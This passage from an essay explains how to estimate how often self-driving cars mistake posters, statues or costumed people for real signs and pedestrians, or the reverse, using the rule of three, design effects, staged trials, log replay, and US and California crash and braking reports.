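where *A* and *B* are the numbers that each search found and *C* is the number that both found. If the lists give 800 encounters, the second model gives 600, and 480 appear in both, the estimated total is 1,000. The searches together found 920, so about 80 are missing. If both searches tend to miss the same strange objects, the true number is higher.

These checks require the cars to keep the data. A car that saves footage only after hard braking discards the drives past a site that it handled correctly. The company could instead have its cars save everything within, say, 150 metres of a listed site, plus a random sample from elsewhere.

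### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose that a car fails in a share *p* of encounters and that the encounters are independent. The probability of *n* encounters without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

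*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this limit the *rule of three*, and it also applied to the GhostBusters test. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If its cars meet one relevant object per 500 km, that takes 15 million km. The target and the spacing are both assumptions. The required distance is proportional to the spacing, and published counts of how often cars pass depictions are hard to find.

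A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 encounters, or 24 million km, and two raise it to about 63,000 encounters. The calculation covers only one kind of error. If unusual people and signs are ten times as rare as posters and statues, showing that false rejections stay within the same limit takes 150 million km.

A false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one needless reaction per 5 million km, which many people might accept. The same rate is a much weaker standard for false rejections, because each one could mean that the car fails to stop for a person.

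### The mileage argument

Fifteen million km is short compared with the distances in the best-known argument against proving safety by driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Road deaths in the United States ran at 1.09 per 100 million miles, so by the formula above, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, about 12.5 years.

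Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths involving the cars, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years. They conclude that developers need other ways to demonstrate safety. According to the trade site GlobalSpec, the report's suggestions include simulators, scenario testing and pilot studies.

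Larger fleets weaken the argument about time. Kalra (2016) notes in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. But a company would then have 10,000 cars on public roads before anyone knew how safe they were. Waymo has now driven almost that distance. Its published figures for five areas add up to about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, although that total spans many software versions.

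One reply to Kalra and Paddock is that targeted tests need fewer miles, though most of the reduction comes from testing for a more frequent event. The 15 million km in the example is about 9.3 million miles, which their fleet of 100 cars would cover in about five months. One needless reaction per 5 million km is about 30 times as frequent as one death per 92 million miles, so ruling it out takes about a thirtieth of the driving. Kalra and Paddock themselves found that a few million miles could be enough to show acceptable rates of injuries and crashes, if none happened.

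Choosing routes with frequent encounters reduces the required distance more. On routes with an encounter every 50 km, 30,000 encounters would take 1.5 million km. The reply is sound as long as the claim is limited to these encounters. Kalra and Paddock were asking about safety as a whole, and a clean record with posters and costumes is no evidence of how a system handles ice or drunk drivers.

### Why repeated passes count for less

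Cars on a short route full of billboards keep passing the same billboards. If a car ignores a poster on Monday, it will probably ignore it on Tuesday, so the second pass adds little evidence. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of passes by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of passes per site and *r* is the correlation between results at the same site. If *r* is 0, the result of one pass gives no information about the next. If *r* is 1, a car either always fails at a site or never does.

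If a fleet makes 30,000 clean passes at only 300 sites, *m* is 100. The table shows how much evidence those passes provide for different assumed values of *r*.

| Assumed *r* | Design effect | Effective number of encounters | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 5,042 | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 594 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 1% |

With *r* at 0.5, the bound is about 50 times the target. More driving on the same roads would hardly improve it, because the effective number cannot exceed the number of sites divided by *r*, which is 600 here. The fleet would need more than 15,000 different sites to reach an effective number of 30,000.

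This weakens the evidence from Waymo's mileage. At one encounter per 500 km, 271 million miles would include about 870,000 encounters. If those took place at 5,000 sites and *r* were 0.5, they would be worth at most 10,000 independent encounters, and a clean record would support a bound of 0.03%. The number of sites is a guess, and Waymo is best placed to replace it with a count.

A clean record also makes *r* hard to estimate, because the company has no failures to check for clustering. It could estimate *r* from the detector's confidence scores or from the mistakes of an older software version. Because neither is ideal, and the design effect is only an approximation when failures are this rare, the company should report the bound for a range of values of *r*.

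The log should also group results by the design of the image, as well as by location. If an advertiser puts one poster on 200 bus shelters, the car encounters the same picture 200 times against different backgrounds, and the results will probably be correlated.

### Staged trials for rare cases

Some objects are too rare to collect enough encounters in ordinary driving. If a car meets a hand-painted stop sign once per 100,000 km, which is again an assumption, 300 encounters would take 30 million km. Testers could stage 300 passes in a few weeks. They could also control what the car sees, which would allow them to work out why it reacted. Carr's T-shirt videos don't show why the car reacted, because he never stood in the same place in a plain shirt.

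A good trial puts matched objects in the same place, one at a time:

| Object | Correct response | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Official stop sign on a post | stop | that the car can see and obey a sign here |
| The same sign, printed at the same size in an advertisement | carry on | false acceptance |
| The advertisement without the sign | carry on | whether the panel alone makes the car brake |
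| Hand-painted stop sign put up by a road crew | stop | false rejection |
| Person standing still at a crossing | give way | that the car responds to a motionless person |
| The same person in costume | give way | false rejection |
| Statue of the same height and pose | carry on | false acceptance |
| Empty crossing | carry on | whether the place alone makes the car brake |

Comparing the rows is more informative than reading any one alone. Driving past the statue is a good result only if the car also gives way to the person standing still. A car that gives way to all three figures is safe but hasn't distinguished them. For the trials with people, a safety driver should be ready to brake, and the volunteer should stand behind a barrier that doesn't hide them.

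Testers should randomise the order of the trials and keep the approach speed and lighting the same. They should pick a place where the car's map shows no stop sign. Otherwise the car could stop for the official sign because it is on the map and ignore the printed copy because it isn't, without using the camera image to tell them apart.

By the rule of three, 30 passes without an error give an upper bound of 10% on the error rate, and 300 give 1%. Neither is close to 1 in 10,000, but tests of this size can expose a serious weakness. If a car mistakes one printed sign in ten for a real one, 30 passes have a 96% chance of revealing the error at least once. For the reason given above, 30 posters with one pass each are much better than one poster with 30 passes.

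Trials and field logs are most useful together. The trials estimate how often a car fails with each type of object, the logs show how often it meets that type, and

failures per km = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + …

where *f* is the number of encounters per km with a type of object and *p* is the failure rate for it. If hand-painted stop signs appear once per 100,000 km and 300 clean trials put the failure rate below 1%, the car should miss fewer than one per 10 million km. This assumes that the testers' plywood signs resemble those of real road crews. Testers should collect examples from actual roadworks and make new ones for each round, so that developers can't train on the test.

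### Replaying old encounters through new software

Companies update their software often, and reliability shown in earlier driving may not hold after an update. A company that has logged its sensor data can run the new version on it and compare the two versions on exactly the same posters in the same light. Suppose the old version got 12 encounters wrong and the new one gets 5 wrong. The comparison may show that the update fixed 10 mistakes and introduced 3, which the totals alone would not show.

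Replay stops being accurate once the new version would have driven differently. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared where the old one carried on, the car would be 1.5 metres behind its recorded position after one second and 13.5 metres behind after three. From then on, the recording shows a view the car would not have had, and the driver behind does not brake as they would have. Replay is therefore a good test of whether the software initially mistakes a statue for a person, but not of what happens afterwards. A simulator can redraw the scene from the new position, but the software is then judging a generated image rather than camera footage.

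Recordings from old cameras may also be poor predictors of how a car with new cameras will perform. And if developers train the system on the failures in the log, as they have good reason to do, replaying those failures later tests what the system has memorized rather than how it handles new sites. The company therefore needs to keep all data from some sites out of training.

On a strict reading, every update resets the count of clean encounters to zero. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would cover 15 million km in less than two days, so the obstacle would be the number of different sites rather than mileage. A workable routine is to replay the held-back encounters, repeat the staged trials, release the update to part of the fleet, and start a new count for the new version. The company could carry over older encounters if the update did not change the relevant components.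 This is hard to show for an end-to-end network, since retraining it for one purpose may change how it responds to anything.

### What the public record contains

The data publicly available in 2026 falls far short of such a log. Most of it records crashes, and a car that stops for a poster usually doesn't crash. The table shows what would have to happen for each kind of error to be recorded.

| Record | What leads to an entry | Harmless needless stop | Missed sign or person |
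|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's safety data | crash | not recorded | only if it causes a crash |
| Federal crash reports | crash above certain limits | not recorded | only if it causes such a crash |
| California disengagement reports (ended in 2026) | automated driving switched off | only if the driver took over | only if the driver took over |
| California braking reports (test cars only) | hard braking on faster roads | recorded if the braking is hard enough | only if the car then brakes hard |
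| California immobilisation reports | stranded driverless car | only if someone has to move the car | not recorded |
| California police notices | officer alleges a traffic violation | only if the stop breaks a traffic rule | if an officer sees a violation |

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. These results suggest that false rejections with terrible consequences are not common, but they don't measure how often the cars hesitate at a bus advertisement. Other companies publish less. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, Waymo gives its driverless mileage voluntarily and others do not. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* reports that Tesla's head of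 AI claimed "zero notable incidents" for its robotaxis shortly before a passenger filmed one driving through plastic posts. That claim depends on what Tesla considers notable.

NHTSA, the federal regulator, requires reports only when there is a physical impact. If a robotaxi brakes for a poster and the car behind hits it, the operator must report the crash if someone goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, a vehicle needs towing, or the likely damage exceeds $1,000. The rules for driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot are looser, and the same collision would go unreported if nobody was injured and no airbag went off. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its notice seeking to renew the programme, NHTSA declined to require data on near misses or mileage because of the extra work for companies. It describes the reports as an early warning of defects and says they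 are not meant for comparing companies.

That purpose is reasonable, but it leaves the reports without a denominator for calculating rates. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* adds that the current order does little about companies that under-report. In response to such concerns, NHTSA says it also checks police reports, news stories and owner complaints. Complaints can alert the agency to a stop that caused no harm. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* mentions a four-year NHTSA investigation of needless braking by Teslas.

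### California's new braking reports

California used to require companies to report every *disengagement*, meaning every time a test car's automated mode was switched off. The state's DMV, which licenses automated vehicles, dropped this requirement in rules that took effect in April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that many disengagements were routine or precautionary and were of little use for judging safety. Companies now have to report a test driver's takeover only if a malfunction or degradation kept the system from driving reliably. This sensibly removes noise, but it may also remove some false rejections. If a driver takes over because the car is about to pass a flagger's STOP paddle, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned.

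The new braking reports come closer to recording false acceptances than anything else in the table. A company must report each time a test car in automated mode slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. Each report gives the time, coordinates, speed lost, and type of object the system recognised and braked for.

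This last entry doesn't distinguish depictions from real objects. If a car brakes for a stop sign on a billboard, the report will give the trigger as "stop sign" or something similar, because that is what the system recognised. An earlier draft would have required a full description of what caused each event, which might have revealed the billboard. The California DMV removed that requirement because companies would have had to review the events by hand.

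The coordinates offer a way round this because they have four decimal places, which locates an event to within about 11 metres. An outsider who found several "stop sign" events at a spot with no stop sign could look there for a billboard. That depends on the department publishing the data in usable form, and the rules let companies claim confidentiality for some of what they submit.

The threshold also misses gentler mistakes. A car that slows smoothly from 35 mph at 2 metres per second squared stops in about 60 metres and never triggers a report, even if it stops in the middle of the road because of an advertisement. City streets with limits below 35 mph, where buses and pedestrians are most common, are exempt. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists braking reports for cars under testing permits but not for cars in commercial deployment, which carry the public. Monthly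 reporting began only on 26 August 2026, so there is little data yet.

The same memo introduces a record that could reveal false rejections. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see an automated car apparently break a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice to the department within 72 hours. Driving past a crossing guard's STOP paddle would qualify. The notices will cover only what officers happen to see, so they can't be used to calculate the rate of false rejections.

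### Injury records and open datasets

A needless stop can hurt someone without a collision, so workplace injury records contain some needless stops that no crash database would. TechCrunch obtained US data on injuries to people who test robotaxis for Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, and says Zoox drivers linked the hard braking to false detections. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that a driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. Engadget names "phantom debris" as a frequent cause. None of the three articles mentions a poster or a statue, and all rely on TechCrunch's reading of incomplete records.

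Researchers can also use open driving datasets, some of which focus on the *long tail*, the many kinds of scene that are each very rare. These are a good source of test images and ideas for staged trials, but they can't supply an error rate because their compilers chose unusual scenes and left out most ordinary driving. The footage also shows what one company's cars recorded, so running another company's software on it has all the limits of replay. Labeling is another problem, because even the categories that Huang and colleagues drew up don't include likenesses.

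California could come much closer to the log described here if it extended its braking reports to cars in commercial service and had someone check a random sample of the events, perhaps one in twenty, to record whether the object that triggered the braking was real. Sampling would meet most of the industry's objection to reviewing every event by hand. The reports would still miss gentle stops and false rejections, which only the companies' own logs can show.
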